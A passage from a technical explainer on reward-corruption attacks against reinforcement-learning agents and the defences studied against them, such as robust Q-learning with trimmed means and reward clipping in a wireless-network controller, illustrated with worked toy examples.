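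In a simple pair of this kind, each environment has one state and one action. In the first, the true reward is always 0, but an attacker replaces one reward in a hundred with 10. In the second, there is no attack, and the true reward is 10 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.9, the true values are 0 and 1. The data look the same in both, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, however much data the learner has.

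Robustness can also make a learner's estimate wrong when there is no attack. In the same example, a learner that expects one false reward in a hundred will discard the rare rewards of 10 even if they are genuine, and so estimate the value at 0 instead of 1.

If true rewards never vary, as in the chain, ρ is zero and the lower bound disappears. Robust-TD's bound doesn't shrink in the same way, because it also depends on the size of the true rewards. It also grows when the learner rarely visits some state, and Maity and Mitra give no lower bound showing that this growth is unavoidable.

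### Robust Q-learning

The same idea works for Q-learning. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) starts with a learner that gets a new sample for every state and action in each round. The attacker knows the environment and sees all the data, but at any point in training can have altered the rewards in at most a fraction ε of the rounds so far.

Ordinary Q-learning has no protection against the attacker. Suppose one action earns 1 and another earns −1. If the attacker replaces one in a hundred of each action's rewards, using −199 for the better action and 199 for the worse one, the two average rewards are swapped and the learner comes to prefer the worse action.

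The robust version keeps a separate reward history for each state-action pair and uses a trimmed mean:

1. Split the history into two halves.
2. Use one half to set a low and a high cutoff, which exclude slightly more than a share 8ε of the rewards at each end.
3. In the other half, move any reward beyond a cutoff to that cutoff, and take the average.
4. If the average exceeds a limit based on the known size of true rewards, reduce it to the limit.
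5. Use the result in place of r in the normal Q-learning update.

The guarantee requires ε to be below 1/16, since at that point trimming 8ε from each end would leave nothing. With high probability, the largest error in the Q-table after T rounds is at most of the order of

R / ((1 − γ)^2.5 √T) + R √ε / (1 − γ)

where R limits the size of true rewards and the first term omits logarithmic factors. The first term vanishes as training continues. The second is the ceiling on values again: trimming limits the error in each average reward to a constant times R√ε, and the Bellman equation amplifies this by up to 1 / (1 − γ). In effect, the defence turns an attacker with unlimited perturbations into one with a small Δ. A learner whose action gaps are more than twice the remaining error still chooses the best actions.

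Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, no longer require a new sample for every state and action. Their learner updates one entry at a time as it moves through the environment. It doesn't need the size or variance of the true rewards in advance, because it uses a slowly growing function of time as the limit. The remaining error is still of order √ε, and they prove a lower bound of that order, which the 2024 paper only conjectured. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) considers attacks on the learner's states as well as its rewards.

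Both the trimmed mean and the median of means need a value for ε. Setting it too low may let false rewards through, while setting it too high throws away more genuine information. The learner also has to store its past rewards.

The assumption about where false rewards occur is easier for an attacker to violate. In the 2025 model, chance decides which rewards he can replace, with the same probability everywhere. The attacks that install a policy at low cost instead concentrate their changes on particular actions. For example, an attacker who adds 0.15 to the reward for every push in the chain may alter only 1% of all rewards if the learner seldom pushes, but he alters every reward for pushing. Each recorded reward for pushing is then 0.05, so neither trimming nor taking a median can recover the true −0.1. Xu and colleagues' action-evasion attack also concentrates its changes on chosen actions,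 so these defences would not be effective against it just because it alters a small share of rewards.

A fixed data-collection policy gives the learner some protection against adaptive attacks. In the 2025 analysis, the learner's actions during training don't depend on its Q-table, so an attacker can't use false rewards to lead it from state to state the way Zhang and colleagues' attacker did.

### Cheaper filters and online defences

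Deep learners have no separate reward history for each state and action, so applied work tends to use simpler filters. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) studies a wireless network in which unlicensed users share a frequency band with licensed ones and must keep their interference below a limit. The direct path between the unlicensed transmitter and its receivers is blocked, so a panel of small reflecting elements steers the signal around the obstacle. When the panel has harvested enough energy, it also amplifies the signal.

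The learner uses SAC, one of the hybrid methods. It controls the transmitter's beam and the panel's settings to maximise the unlicensed users' data rate. False rewards could lead it to misuse the spectrum and reduce the network's performance. Tashman and Cherkaoui protect it by clipping rewards to a limited range and filtering out values that are unusual given the rewards' mean and variance. They report that this maintained the users' performance under attack and is fast enough to run in real time.

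They chose simple filters because they consider many other defences too slow or too demanding. One alternative trains the learner in several environments and looks for suspicious variance in the rewards. Another, by Nika and colleagues as Tashman and Cherkaoui summarise it, treats online defence as a bandit game, in which the defender repeatedly chooses an option and learns from its payoff, and gives algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than time. This guarantee helps the victim only if regret is measured in true rewards, because low regret on false rewards is what lets an attacker steer a learner with little change to its rewards.

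Clipping works well against large perturbations. In the chain, where true rewards range from −0.1 to 0.9, it removes the penalty of 1.5 for moving right from the left end by raising the resulting reward of −1.6 back to −0.1. But it doesn't affect the bonus of 0.15 for pushing, because the resulting reward of 0.05 is within the true range.

A statistical filter also misses the bonus, and it can harm learning even when nobody is attacking. A learner that moves at random from the left end of the chain takes 20 steps on average to reach the goal, so about one reward in 20 is 0.9 and the rest are −0.1. The 0.9 is more than four standard deviations above the mean. A filter that discards rewards more than three standard deviations from the mean would remove the only reward that marks the goal.
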